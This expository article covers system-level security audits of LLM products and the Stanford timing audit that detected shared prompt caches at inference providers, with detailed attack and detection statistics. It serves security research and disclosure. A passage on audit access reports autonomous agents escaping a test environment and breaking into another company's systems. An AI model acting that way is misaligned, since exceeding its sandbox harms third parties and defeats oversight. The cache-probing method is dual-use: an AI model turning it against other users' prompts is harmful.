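# Security audits of whole LLM applications, and how prompt caching leaks are detected

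## The parts of an LLM product and how prompt caching works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Most people use one through a product that a company has built around it, such as ChatGPT, a coding tool or an insurer's claims assistant. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define such a system by its components: a user interface, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), databases, modules that process input and output, and the model itself. User data passes through all of these, and a component can leak it even when the model works as intended. Moia and colleagues describe one such leak in ChatGPT, where a problem in an open-source library exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

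A system-level audit examines every part of a deployed LLM product and the connections between the parts. It is broader than the usual evaluation of AI, in which developers run benchmarks on a model before release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, call such benchmarking the dominant practice and argue that it gives only a narrow view of what happens once people use the system.

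Prompt caching is one of the parts of an LLM product that can leak information. Companies that run models save some of the computation done on one prompt and reuse it for later ones, which makes answers faster and cheaper. If several customers share the cache, the speed of an answer can reveal what someone else recently sent.

### One request, from browser to model and back

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule of thumb for dividing an LLM system into parts, which is to separate them wherever there is a change in who can reach the data, what is exposed, or which controls govern access. The rule works well for a single request because the same text passes through several companies on its way to the model.

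Suppose an employee of an insurance firm opens the firm's claims assistant, pastes in a customer's letter and asks whether the policy covers the damage. While the letter is in the browser, scripts running in the page can read it, including any analytics or advertising code the developer has added from other companies. The browser then encrypts the text and sends it. The internet provider and whoever runs the office Wi-Fi can't read the text, but they can see the size and timing of the packets.

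The firm's application code receives the request on a server and decrypts it. Anyone with administrative rights over that server may be able to see the question, the employee's identity and the earlier conversation. The code then assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may call, the conversation so far and, at the end, the new question. Often it also searches the firm's documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt, a step called retrieval.

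Retrieval brings in other people's data, which the staff who run the document store can see. If they have set the permissions carelessly, the employee can see it too. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a user may retrieve documents they have no right to see even when the model itself is safe. A retrieved document may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction.

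The prompt may then go to a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one of several companies that run models. The gateway handles the whole prompt and answer in readable form. It often forwards requests under its own account, so the company running the model may treat thousands of customers as one.

An inference provider is a company that runs the model and answers requests over an API. Its systems check the account, screen the prompt for abuse and choose a machine, where a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang feeds the prompt to the model. One engine commonly handles requests from many customers, called tenants, on the same graphics processors (GPUs), and the provider must keep their data apart. The engine's cache is on the same machines and holds intermediate results from prompts that various tenants have sent in the last few minutes or hours. Nobody outside the provider can read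 the cache directly.

The answer returns along the same route, so everyone who could see the prompt can also see the answer. Any of these parties may also log both. Logs can be kept for weeks after the request, and people who had no role in answering it can read them. Natanzi and Tang list an insider with privileged access to logs and prompts as a separate type of attacker.

How long a provider keeps this material depends on the contract and, increasingly, on the model. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions. Eligible customers can instead get zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store a request or its answer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff cannot review these customers' content. However, OpenAI lists some API endpoints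 that may still store "application state" with ZDR switched on.

Anthropic does not keep conversation content from its API by default, according to its *API and data retention*, except for what it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them, so customers of those models cannot have ZDR. OpenAI is testing a different approach, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while leaving ZDR in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An auditor has to remember that each of these promises covers only one company's storage. A ZDR agreement between the insurer and its provider does not cover the insurer's own server logs or a gateway between the two.

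### What testing the model alone misses

An examiner who tests only the model can ask it for secrets, try to make it recite its training data and record how often these attempts succeed, but this leaves out the rest of the system. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) observed that most privacy protections assume that models "exist in a vacuum", whereas real ones are deployed with filters and other components.

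A side channel is an unintended signal that carries information about protected data. The term comes from cryptography, where attackers have recovered secrets by measuring how much power a device draws or how long a calculation takes. The cipher itself may be sound, because the leak comes from its implementation. Debenedetti and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They use the term "privacy side channel" for cases where an attacker can probe the components around a model and learn significantly more about its training data, or about other users' queries, than they could from the model alone. Their attacks need no physical access, and most require only the ability to send queries and see the results, and some knowledge of which components the system uses.

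One of their examples is a filter that protects a model against people who send long series of near-identical queries to find its weak spots. The filter keeps a record of recent queries from all users and rejects any new query that closely resembles one in the record. An attacker can therefore check a guess about what others have sent by submitting it. If the filter rejects the guess, somebody has probably sent something very similar. The researchers tried this on an image classifier, with 1,000 pictures standing in for other users' queries and 1,000 that nobody had sent, and the attack correctly identified which were which in all 2,000 cases. Testing the classifier alone could not have uncovered the leak, because the classifier keeps no record of queries. Keeping a separate record for each user would close the leak, but an attacker could then evade the filter by opening several accounts.

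Another experiment tested a filter that stops a model from reproducing its training data word for word. The researchers added such a filter to GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, and put 1,000 private cryptographic keys on the filter's list of forbidden text. The model had never seen the keys. By prompting it to produce candidate text and watching which continuations the filter blocked, they recovered about 90 percent of the keys, though this took some 340,000 queries. This was a simulation, but they also probed the corresponding filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users, and inferred that its training data collection had ended around October 2021.

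Even a mathematical guarantee can fail in this way. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence a model. The limit is a number, ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Removing near-duplicates from the training data is also a common privacy measure, but when the researchers did this first, ε for the whole system rose from a nominal 1 to at least 7.5. The nominal value was too low because it was calculated without considering that a single example could now determine whether many others stayed in the data.

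The query filter that Debenedetti and colleagues examined has much the same structure as a shared cache, although they did not study prompt caches. Many users fill the filter's store, and its contents change what the next user observes. The filter also supports Natanzi and Tang's view that privacy is a property of the whole application. They note that leaks from model weights, retrieval stores and logs need different remedies, and that a defence against memorization will not protect a document store that the wrong people can access.

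### What an auditor can see

An audit's findings depend on what the auditor is allowed to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a common scale for access to the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs, white-box access extends to the model's weights and internal activations, and gray-box access falls in between. The paper also lists a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, documentation and logs. Outside-the-box access usually matters more for a system-level audit. For example, an auditor could have all the weights of the insurer's model and still not know that the claims page sends a copy of each question to an advertising company.

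An auditor limited to outside queries can record what the browser sends and to whom, time the responses, and try known attacks. This needs no permission beyond an ordinary account, and a positive result is hard for the company to dispute. A negative result is weaker evidence, because there may be a leak that queries don't reach. Source code shows the routes data could take, including ones that only a rare error triggers, but not how the company has configured the running system. Internal logs are the best evidence of what actually happened, but they cover only what someone chose to record. They are also full of user data, so giving an auditor access exposes that data to one more party.

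Vadlamani and colleagues describe how much access different auditors typically get. Outside researchers and civil society groups work with black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors get somewhat more, regulators may also review documentation or logs, and only a company's own teams routinely see everything. Vadlamani and colleagues also describe "operational audits", which examine infrastructure such as data pipelines and logging, and stress that failures can arise where subsystems connect. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise includes logs and infrastructure details among the evidence for system-level audits, but warns that wider access to a company's most sensitive assets creates its own risks.

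In practice, companies give outsiders little access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

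More access does not always make an audit better, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far inside a model each could look, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the auditors measured whether a classifier treats two groups alike, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access to the model's internals. That access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off one answer as another. Deeper access did not always help auditors spot kinds of lies they had not trained on. The experiments concern access to a model's layers, and the researchers leave code and logs to later work, so the results apply only loosely to system-level audits. They do suggest choosing the access to fit the question. For example, outsiders can often use just a few accounts and many queries to tell whether a provider shares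 its prompt cache among customers.

### Prompt caching step by step

An LLM works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. The serving engine converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens, which the model handles in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

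What links the tokens is a calculation called attention. In each layer of the model, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position *i*, the model compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to that position, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

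Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, and *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The engine uses the keys and values of earlier tokens for every later token, so it stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. This saves work within a single request. Prompt caching keeps the KV cache after the request ends and reuses it when a new prompt begins with the same tokens.

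The reuse is exact because the sums above stop at position *i*. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. The result of attention at position *i* then depends only on tokens 1 to *i*, and feeds into the next layer. The same holds in every later layer, so the keys and values at position *i* never depend on later tokens. If two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens, they also share the keys and values for those tokens, whatever follows. Practically all chat models have this one-directional design, which is called decoder-only. In an encoder, every token attends to every other, so changing the last word alters the results for the first, and the engine cannot reuse a prefix.

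*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) gives a small example in which each word counts as one token and the cache holds the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps". If somebody then sends "The quick brown fox runs", the two prompts share a four-token prefix, so the engine can reuse the keys and values for those tokens and need only compute the fifth. This is a cache hit. The prompt "A quick brown fox jumps" also has four words in common with the cached one, but its first word differs, which affects everything after it. The two prompts share no prefix, so the engine has to compute all five tokens, which is a cache miss.

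In practice, providers don't cache prompts as short as these. OpenAI sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens for its current models. The prefix that must match begins with tool definitions and developer instructions, followed by the earlier conversation, so an attacker who guesses at somebody's question must reproduce all of that too. If the attacker uses the same application, much of this text already matches, because the application adds its own instructions to everybody's prompts. Newer systems also save and look up prefixes only at certain breakpoints, such as the end of a message, so a guess that is right for only half a message may not produce a hit.

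A cache hit shortens the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. TTFT consists of network delay, any wait for a free machine, prefill, and the production of one token. If *m* of a prompt's *n* tokens are cached, only *n* − *m* need prefill. The saving can be large. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, describes conversations at Cloudflare, an inference provider, in which every turn resends all the previous turns. Requests can run to nearly 256,000 tokens, and the new part is usually a few lines. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports reductions in TTFT of up to 80 percent. Customers also save money, so neither they nor providers have much reason to give up caching. OpenAI calculates that processing the same prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times the usual price of processing it once, compared with ten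 times that price without a cache.

Each machine keeps its own cache, so a request benefits only if it reaches a machine that already holds the prefix. OpenAI chooses the machine partly by a hash, a short fingerprint, of the prompt's first tokens, and Chen and colleagues let customers label a session so that its requests go to the same place. When someone tests for cache hits, a slow answer may therefore mean only that the request went to a different machine.

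Cache entries also expire, and a longer lifetime gives a stranger more time to look for them. When OpenAI announced the feature, it removed all entries within an hour of their last use. It now keeps some for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts with each use, and a one-hour option at extra cost.

Providers point out that the cache holds keys and values, not the text of the prompt. This gives real but incomplete protection if somebody steals the cache's contents. It doesn't protect against a timing attack, because the attacker never reads the cache and only notices that a response came back faster. Prompts can still be cached under ZDR. For customers with ZDR, OpenAI defaults to the shorter, in-memory retention on models that offer a choice, and an Anthropic help page warns that allowing prompt caching may override the ZDR controls.

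### Levels of cache sharing

How much a cache hit can reveal depends on whose prompts could have caused it. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of cache sharing. They define a user as one person with a login, and an organization as a group of users with common billing and administration, such as a company.

| Level of cache sharing | Whose earlier prompts can produce a hit | What someone else could learn |
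| --- | --- | --- |
| Per user | Only the user's own | Nothing about other users |
| Per organization | Those of anyone in the same organization | Whether a colleague recently sent a prompt with a given beginning |
| Global | Those of any customer of the provider | Whether anyone at all recently sent a prompt with a given beginning |

The attacker learns only whether a guess is correct, not who sent the prompt. This is not useful when the guess is a common opening. It becomes serious when most of a prompt is predictable and the private part is short, as in a standard medical form where only the name and diagnosis vary. The attacker can then try different names and diagnoses in the form and see which version gets a fast response. Gu and colleagues say such templates are a more likely target than free text.

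Sharing a cache within an organization may be harmless for a small firm, though Gu and colleagues see a slight risk where some members, such as a chief executive, know things that others should not. The risk is greater when the organization is an application with thousands of customers. All their requests reach the provider under the developer's account, so people who have never met may share a cache. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, which it calls "cache-hit probing", and suggests that developers attach a separate key to each customer's requests, which also keeps their cache reuse separate. An attacker may not need to measure response times here. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of cached tokens in each API response, and an application that passes this number on to its users gives them a much clearer signal than response times would.

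The large providers now rule out sharing caches globally in their documentation. OpenAI does not share caches across organizations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions. Anthropic's own API also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, but customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service get separation only by organization.

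### Semantic caching and earlier timing attacks

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which is easily confused with prompt caching. A semantic cache stores finished answers. When a new question arrives, the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with stored questions, and returns the old answer if it finds a close enough match. "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password, what now?" might get the same answer, without the LLM running for the second question. With prompt caching, the LLM still writes a new answer every time but doesn't have to reprocess the cached part of the prompt.

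Semantic caching is in some ways worse for privacy than prompt caching. An attacker can get a hit with a question that only approximates the original, and a hit in a shared cache may return an answer written for somebody else. Gu and colleagues did not test semantic caches but think they are likely to be vulnerable to similar timing attacks.

Timing attacks on caches are much older than LLMs. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory, and from 2005 onwards researchers used the resulting time differences to extract keys for AES, a standard encryption method. Web browsers keep copies of files they have downloaded, and in 2000 Edward Felten and Michael Schneider showed that a website could time the loading of such files to learn which other sites a visitor had been to. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks on processors in 2018 also used cache timing to read secrets. An attacker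 on the same machine can measure these differences precisely. Across the internet, network delays and busy servers make the gap between a hit and a miss harder to measure. One fast answer is therefore weak evidence of a hit, and Gu and colleagues had to compare hundreds of response times with a statistical test.

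## The Stanford audit of seventeen providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and four colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 inference providers to learn which cached prompts and which customers shared a cache. Anthropic had launched prompt caching as a public feature that August, and OpenAI did so on October 1. Other companies may have been caching prompts without announcing it. The researchers had only ordinary customer accounts, so nearly all their evidence consists of response times measured from California. Several providers changed their systems before the paper came out in 2025, so the results describe the services as they were in autumn 2024.

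### Hits, misses and the null hypothesis

Gu, Li and colleagues framed the audit as a test of two hypotheses in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the paper that served as a Stanford senior project. The null hypothesis is that the API does not cache prompts, meaning it stores nothing about a prompt that affects how quickly it answers later ones. The alternative hypothesis is that it does store something that would make a repeated prompt faster to answer, such as keys and values or finished answers.

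To test whether an API caches prompts, the researchers designed one procedure that tries to cause cache hits and another that causes misses. If the API does not cache, both procedures produce only misses, and their response times follow the same distribution. If it does, the times from the hit procedure should tend to be shorter. An outsider can therefore detect caching by comparing the two sets of response times.

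The miss procedure sends a prompt that nobody has sent before, made of random letters separated by spaces, such as "m x N j R". Common tokenizers split text at spaces, so 5,000 letters make exactly 5,000 tokens, plus a few formatting tokens that the provider adds to every prompt. With 52 possible letters, counting capitals, two such prompts share their first five letters about once in 380 million times, and their first ten about once in 10<sup>17</sup>. Even a ten-token match would save too little time to measure, so accidental hits are not a realistic concern.

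In the hit procedure, a "victim" account sends a new random prompt up to 25 times in a row to get it into the cache. An "attacker" account then sends a prompt, and the researchers time the response. In most tests, the attacker's prompt was the victim's with the last 250 tokens replaced by new random letters. The researchers made sure that the first replacement differed from the original, so the two prompts shared exactly their first 4,750 tokens. A system that stores only finished answers would have none for the altered prompt, so a faster response points to reuse of the KV cache or something very similar.

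For the timed requests, the researchers limited the answer to one token, which makes the total response time equal to the time to first token (TTFT). More than half of the APIs also returned a processing time measured on the server, often in undocumented header fields, which excludes network delay. The researchers collected cache hits and misses in random order, so a busy period at the provider would tend to slow both alike.

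This design has a small gap because the hit procedure sends up to 25 extra requests just before the timed one, and the miss procedure does not. If recent traffic sped up the next request for another reason, such as the provider having just started another machine, hits would look faster even without a cache. Sending 25 unrelated prompts before each miss would have ruled this out. This explanation is unlikely, though, because the same procedure showed no difference on 13 of the 22 model APIs in the study, and on two others the difference disappeared when the victim and attacker belonged to separate organizations.

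### How large a difference counts

For each test the researchers collected 250 times from each procedure and compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. The test works with cumulative curves. For any time *t*, the hit curve gives the share of hit-procedure responses that arrived within *t* seconds, and the miss curve gives the same share for misses. If hits are faster, their curve rises earlier. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two curves:

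$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

If 60 percent of the hit-procedure responses arrive within 0.4 seconds but only 30 percent of the misses do, the gap at that point is 0.3. This version of the test is one-sided because it counts only gaps where hits are faster. The KS test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it suits response times, which usually include a few very slow answers that would distort a comparison of averages.

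A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. For *n* hits and *m* misses, a standard approximation for the one-sided test is

$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{2nm}{n+m} D^2\right),$$

which becomes exp(−250 *D*²) when both numbers are 250. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 100 million. The natural logarithm of 10<sup>8</sup> is 18.42, so *D*² must be at least 18.42/250 = 0.0737, and *D* at least 0.27. In other words, there must be some cutoff time at which at least 68 more of the 250 hit-procedure responses than of the 250 misses have arrived.

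The researchers then made the threshold stricter. In most tests they tried one victim request, then 5, then 25, and stopped at the first significant result. Making up to three attempts raises the chance of a false alarm, so they divided the threshold by three (the Bonferroni correction). Where they had both client-side and server-side times, they also divided it by two. The strictest threshold was thus about 1.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, which raises the required gap only slightly, to 0.28. The p-value falls steeply as the gap grows, and a gap of 0.5 gives a p-value below 10<sup>−27</sup>. Many of the APIs with caching had p-values many orders of magnitude below the threshold.

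A p-value threshold of 10<sup>−8</sup> is much stricter than the 0.05 or 0.01 that most sciences accept, but it suits an audit that publicly names companies. The results table covers 44 combinations of an API and a level of sharing. If no provider had cached anything, the chance of at least one false accusation among them would have been below one in two million, as long as the timings met the test's assumptions.

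The strict threshold makes it easier to miss a cache that has only a small effect on timing. If caching opened a gap of only 0.2 between the curves, the p-value would typically be around 5 in 100,000, which would be strong evidence in most other settings but would miss the threshold here. Detecting a gap that small at the same threshold would take nearly 500 samples from each procedure. A negative result therefore means that the researchers found no large timing difference, but the provider could still have had a cache.

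### Four tests in order, and what they cost

The researchers ran up to four tests on each API and went on to the next only if they had detected caching in the one before:

1. The same user sends exactly the same prompt, with 25 victim requests. This shows whether there is any caching.
2. The same user sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. This shows whether the API reuses prefixes.
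3. Two users in the same organization play the victim and the attacker. The researchers skipped this test where a provider had no organizations or they could not use the feature.
4. The victim and the attacker belong to different organizations. A positive result means that the provider shares its cache globally.

The price of a test depends mainly on the victim requests. With 25 of them, each hit sample takes 26 prompts and each miss sample takes one. That makes 27 prompts of 5,000 tokens, repeated 250 times:

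$$250 \times (25 + 1 + 1) \times 5{,}000 = 33.75 \text{ million tokens}$$

The chat models in the audit cost between $0.05 and $0.25 per million prompt tokens, so one test cost between $1.69 and $8.44. A test with a single victim request uses only 3.75 million tokens and costs between 19 and 94 cents. The researchers kept costs down by choosing each company's cheapest current chat model, or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 (openly available models from Meta) at providers that mainly host open models. A journalist, customer or regulator could afford to run the same test.

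### Eight providers with caching, seven with global sharing

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of these, one organization's request could hit a prompt cached by another. The table lists the nine APIs where they detected caching. Average precision measures how well a single response time distinguishes a cache hit from a miss, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

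| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision, client timing | Average precision, server timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.80 | not available |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.84 | not available |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
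| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.90 | not available |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | Global | 1 | not available | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Per organization | 1 | 0.84 | not available |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Per organization | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The researchers detected no caching on the other 13 APIs, which belonged to Amazon, Azure, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together.

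The audit found different levels of cache sharing in two OpenAI models. OpenAI counts as one of the seven because text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into numbers for use in search, shared its cache across organizations. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, shared its cache only within an organization. This matched OpenAI's published policy, described in *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024), that only members of the same organization could access shared caches. Because the policy did not hold for the embedding model, an auditor has to test each of a company's APIs separately.

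The results also varied between hosts of the same model, so testing the model alone could not have predicted them. Llama 3.1 8B had a global cache at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton and Perplexity, while the researchers detected none at Hyperbolic, OctoAI or Together. They detected caching of Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic but not at Amazon, and of GPT-4o mini at OpenAI but not at Azure.

Some of the providers had announced caching, which gives a rough check on the method. The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini exactly matched the level of cache sharing that Anthropic and OpenAI documented, and the audit also detected the caching that Fireworks had announced. It missed caching at DeepSeek, the fourth provider known to be using it. Four providers are too few to estimate how often the method misses a cache, but the miss at DeepSeek shows that the 13 negative results don't prove there were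 no caches.

On five of the nine APIs, a single victim request was enough for detection. These cases are more worrying for privacy, since people seldom send the same long prompt many times within minutes. The text-embedding-3-small APIs at OpenAI and Azure needed 25 requests. One likely reason for the difference is that the attacker's request may be routed to a different machine from the victim's. Repeating the victim request puts copies of the prompt on more machines.

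### From detecting a cache to recognizing one hit

The audit tests whether cache hits are faster than misses in general. An attacker has the harder task of determining whether a particular response was a hit.

Detecting a cache from many responses is much easier than telling whether a single response was a hit. Suppose an attacker calls every response faster than some cutoff a hit and the rest misses. If hits and misses are equally common, the share of correct calls is half the share of hits below the cutoff plus half the share of misses above it. With the best cutoff, this equals (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the audit's test statistic. At the audit's threshold, where *D* is 0.27, the attacker is right about 64 percent of the time, not much better than chance. The same *D* across 250 responses from each procedure gives the auditor a p-value of one in 100 million. With 1,000 responses from each,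 the auditor could detect a cache for which the best cutoff was right only 57 percent of the time.

An attacker can't collect more samples by repeating a guess, because sending it the first time puts it in the cache. A fast second response may only be a hit on the attacker's own first attempt. To get another valid measurement, the attacker has to wait until the victim sends the prompt again. The auditor controls both accounts and can start over with a new random prompt every time. The attacker's difficulty in repeating measurements is one reason Gu and colleagues could not turn their results into a practical way to extract whole prompts, although they did not claim that this was impossible.

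The researchers used average precision to measure how well an attacker could identify cache hits from response times. The attacker flags responses faster than a chosen cutoff as hits. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really came from the hit procedure, and recall is the share of all hit-procedure responses that are flagged. A very low cutoff flags only the fastest responses, so precision is usually high and recall low. Raising the cutoff catches more hits but also flags more misses. Average precision summarizes all possible cutoffs by averaging precision over the different levels of recall.

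Most of the scores were around 0.8. The precision-recall curves are more informative than these averages because they show near-perfect precision up to moderate recall. An attacker could therefore miss many cache hits and still be fairly sure that the fastest responses were hits. At Replicate, where the score rounds to 1.00, timing separated hits from misses almost completely.

Some requests in the hit procedure must have gone to machines that had not cached the prompt. These were really misses, but the researchers had to count them as hits, so average precision understates how well timing separates true hits from misses. It is still a fair measure of an attack, since the attacker's requests go through the same routing.

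A more serious limitation is that half of the responses in the audit came from the hit procedure, while most real guesses are wrong. For example, if a cutoff flags 100 of 250 hits and 2 of 250 misses, 98 percent of the flagged responses are hits. If only one guess in 1,000 is actually in the cache, the same cutoff flags about 20 misses for every hit, and the precision drops to about 5 percent. An average precision of 0.8 is enough for an attacker with a short list of likely prompts, but not for one searching through thousands of possibilities.

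Server-side times raised the score from 0.79 to 0.86 on GPT-4o mini, but elsewhere the client-side and server-side scores were within 0.02 of each other, and at Lepton the client-side score was slightly higher. At Fireworks, most client-side times were between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds and most server-side times between 0.03 and 0.10, so the server's own work was a small part of the time the client measured. A constant network delay doesn't make hits and misses harder to tell apart, because it adds the same amount to both. Only variation in the delay hides the difference, and the delay evidently did not vary much over connections to large providers.

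### Prompt length, shared prefix and model size

The scores above come from prompts of 5,000 tokens, which are far longer than most questions. The researchers also tested lengths from 5 to 5,000 tokens at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, the three providers where they had detected global sharing after a single victim request. They did this once with identical prompts and once with the last 5 percent changed. Average precision was fairly high and stable above roughly 1,000 tokens. It fell to chance as the length approached zero, because skipping the prefill of a few dozen tokens saves almost no time.

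In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts at 1,000 tokens and varied the length of the matching prefix from 25 tokens to all 1,000. Average precision again fell towards chance as the prefix got shorter. Detection therefore depends on how many tokens the engine can skip, and a short match is hard to detect even in a long prompt.

The audit made the easiest possible comparison, between a hit with at least 95 percent of the prompt in the cache and a miss with practically none. A realistic attack can be harder. An attacker guessing a name in a standard form compares two prompts that begin with the same cached text, so the right guess saves only the time for the name and whatever matches after it. If the name comes near the top and is followed by 2,000 tokens of fixed wording, only the right guess allows all of those tokens to be reused from the cache. If the name comes at the very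 end, the difference is a token or two. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

The Stanford researchers tested the effect of model size on Fireworks, which hosted the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With 2,000-token prompts, they detected caching at every size and found no clear relationship between size and average precision. A larger model takes more computation per token, so a cache hit should save more time, but providers normally run larger models on more or faster GPUs, which could cancel out the effect.

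*CacheSolidarity* (2026), a paper on preventing such leaks, lists four conditions that together determine the strength of the timing signal: model size, prefix length, system load and hardware. The two findings are compatible if model size and hardware change together on a commercial service. Average precision therefore depends on the deployment and the day, so an auditor who reports a score should also report the prompt length, the model and the time of the test.

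### The cache that timing did not reveal

In August 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) announced that caching cut the delay before the first token from 13 seconds to half a second on a 128,000-token prompt, and that each user's cache was isolated. Its API reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. Gu and colleagues used these counts to confirm that their procedure for producing cache hits worked. They still found no statistically significant difference in timing between hits and misses, even with a two-sided test, which would also have detected hits that were slower than misses.

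The researchers knew that DeepSeek's cache was working, but 250 measurements from each procedure did not reveal it. This is different from a failure to cause hits. One possible reason is that DeepSeek kept its cache on disk, and loading the stored results takes time. Another is prompt length. If the time saving DeepSeek advertised were proportional to length, it would be about half a second on 5,000 tokens, but the work of attention grows faster than prompt length, so the saving on a short prompt is smaller than that. Variable waiting times on busy machines could have hidden the remaining difference.

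The DeepSeek result shows why an audit should use reported token counts where they exist. DeepSeek reports cache hits and misses in separate fields, so a single response shows whether the cache was used, which 500 timings could not. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of companies that relay requests to model providers, also uses reported counts, to keep network timing out of its main experiment. However, the auditor has to trust the provider to report the counts correctly. Timing measurements don't depend on that trust, but the absence of a timing difference proves little. A careful auditor would use both methods and investigate any disagreement between them.

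Auditors can also use the counts to avoid a wrong conclusion about sharing. At DeepSeek, timings alone would have shown no difference between organizations even if all customers had shared one cache. The researchers' further tests confirmed DeepSeek's statement that it did not share the cache across users.

### What a cache hit revealed about an OpenAI model

The same measurements also revealed something about the internal design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, about which OpenAI had published nothing. The model converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The leading openly available embedding models include both encoders and decoder-only models.

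Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small produced cache hits for prompts with the same beginning but different endings. An encoder can't reuse a shared prefix like this, so if the model is a Transformer, the type of network used in practically all current language models, it must be decoder-only.

One possible objection was that OpenAI stored finished embeddings and returned an old one when a new text looked similar enough. The researchers checked this by changing the end of a prompt. The embedding changed too, so the model had evidently processed the new ending.

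When the researchers sent identical text repeatedly, the embedding differed from the usual one by around 0.00001 in each number whenever the answer came back noticeably faster. This happened consistently with different random prompts. They hypothesize that the system stores keys and values with fewer digits than it uses when computing them afresh. Reusing stored values should in theory give exactly the same result, but rounding them can change it slightly. The researchers also saw slightly different embeddings when answers were unusually slow, and could not explain why.

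This trace matters for detection because it is in the answer itself, so a provider that delayed every cache hit to take as long as a miss would still return the slightly different numbers. The researchers did not measure how reliably the numbers alone would identify a hit, so it is unclear how useful they would be to an attacker.

Timing tests can indicate a model's design only when they detect caching. The audit also covered embedding models from Cohere, Google and Mistral and detected no caching in them. These models could be encoders, or decoder-only models that have no cache or have one that timing doesn't show.

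This leak exposes no personal data. Gu and colleagues think providers do not necessarily have to fix it, though someone may find more serious attacks of this type. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI models, still classes the result as a leak. Isolating customers from each other would not prevent it, because the researchers needed only cache hits on their own prompts.

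### Disclosure, fixes and repeating the audit

In October 2024 the researchers reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited 60 days before publishing. During that time several providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations, which was the researchers' main recommendation. OpenAI fixed the global sharing on text-embedding-3-small before the paper appeared.

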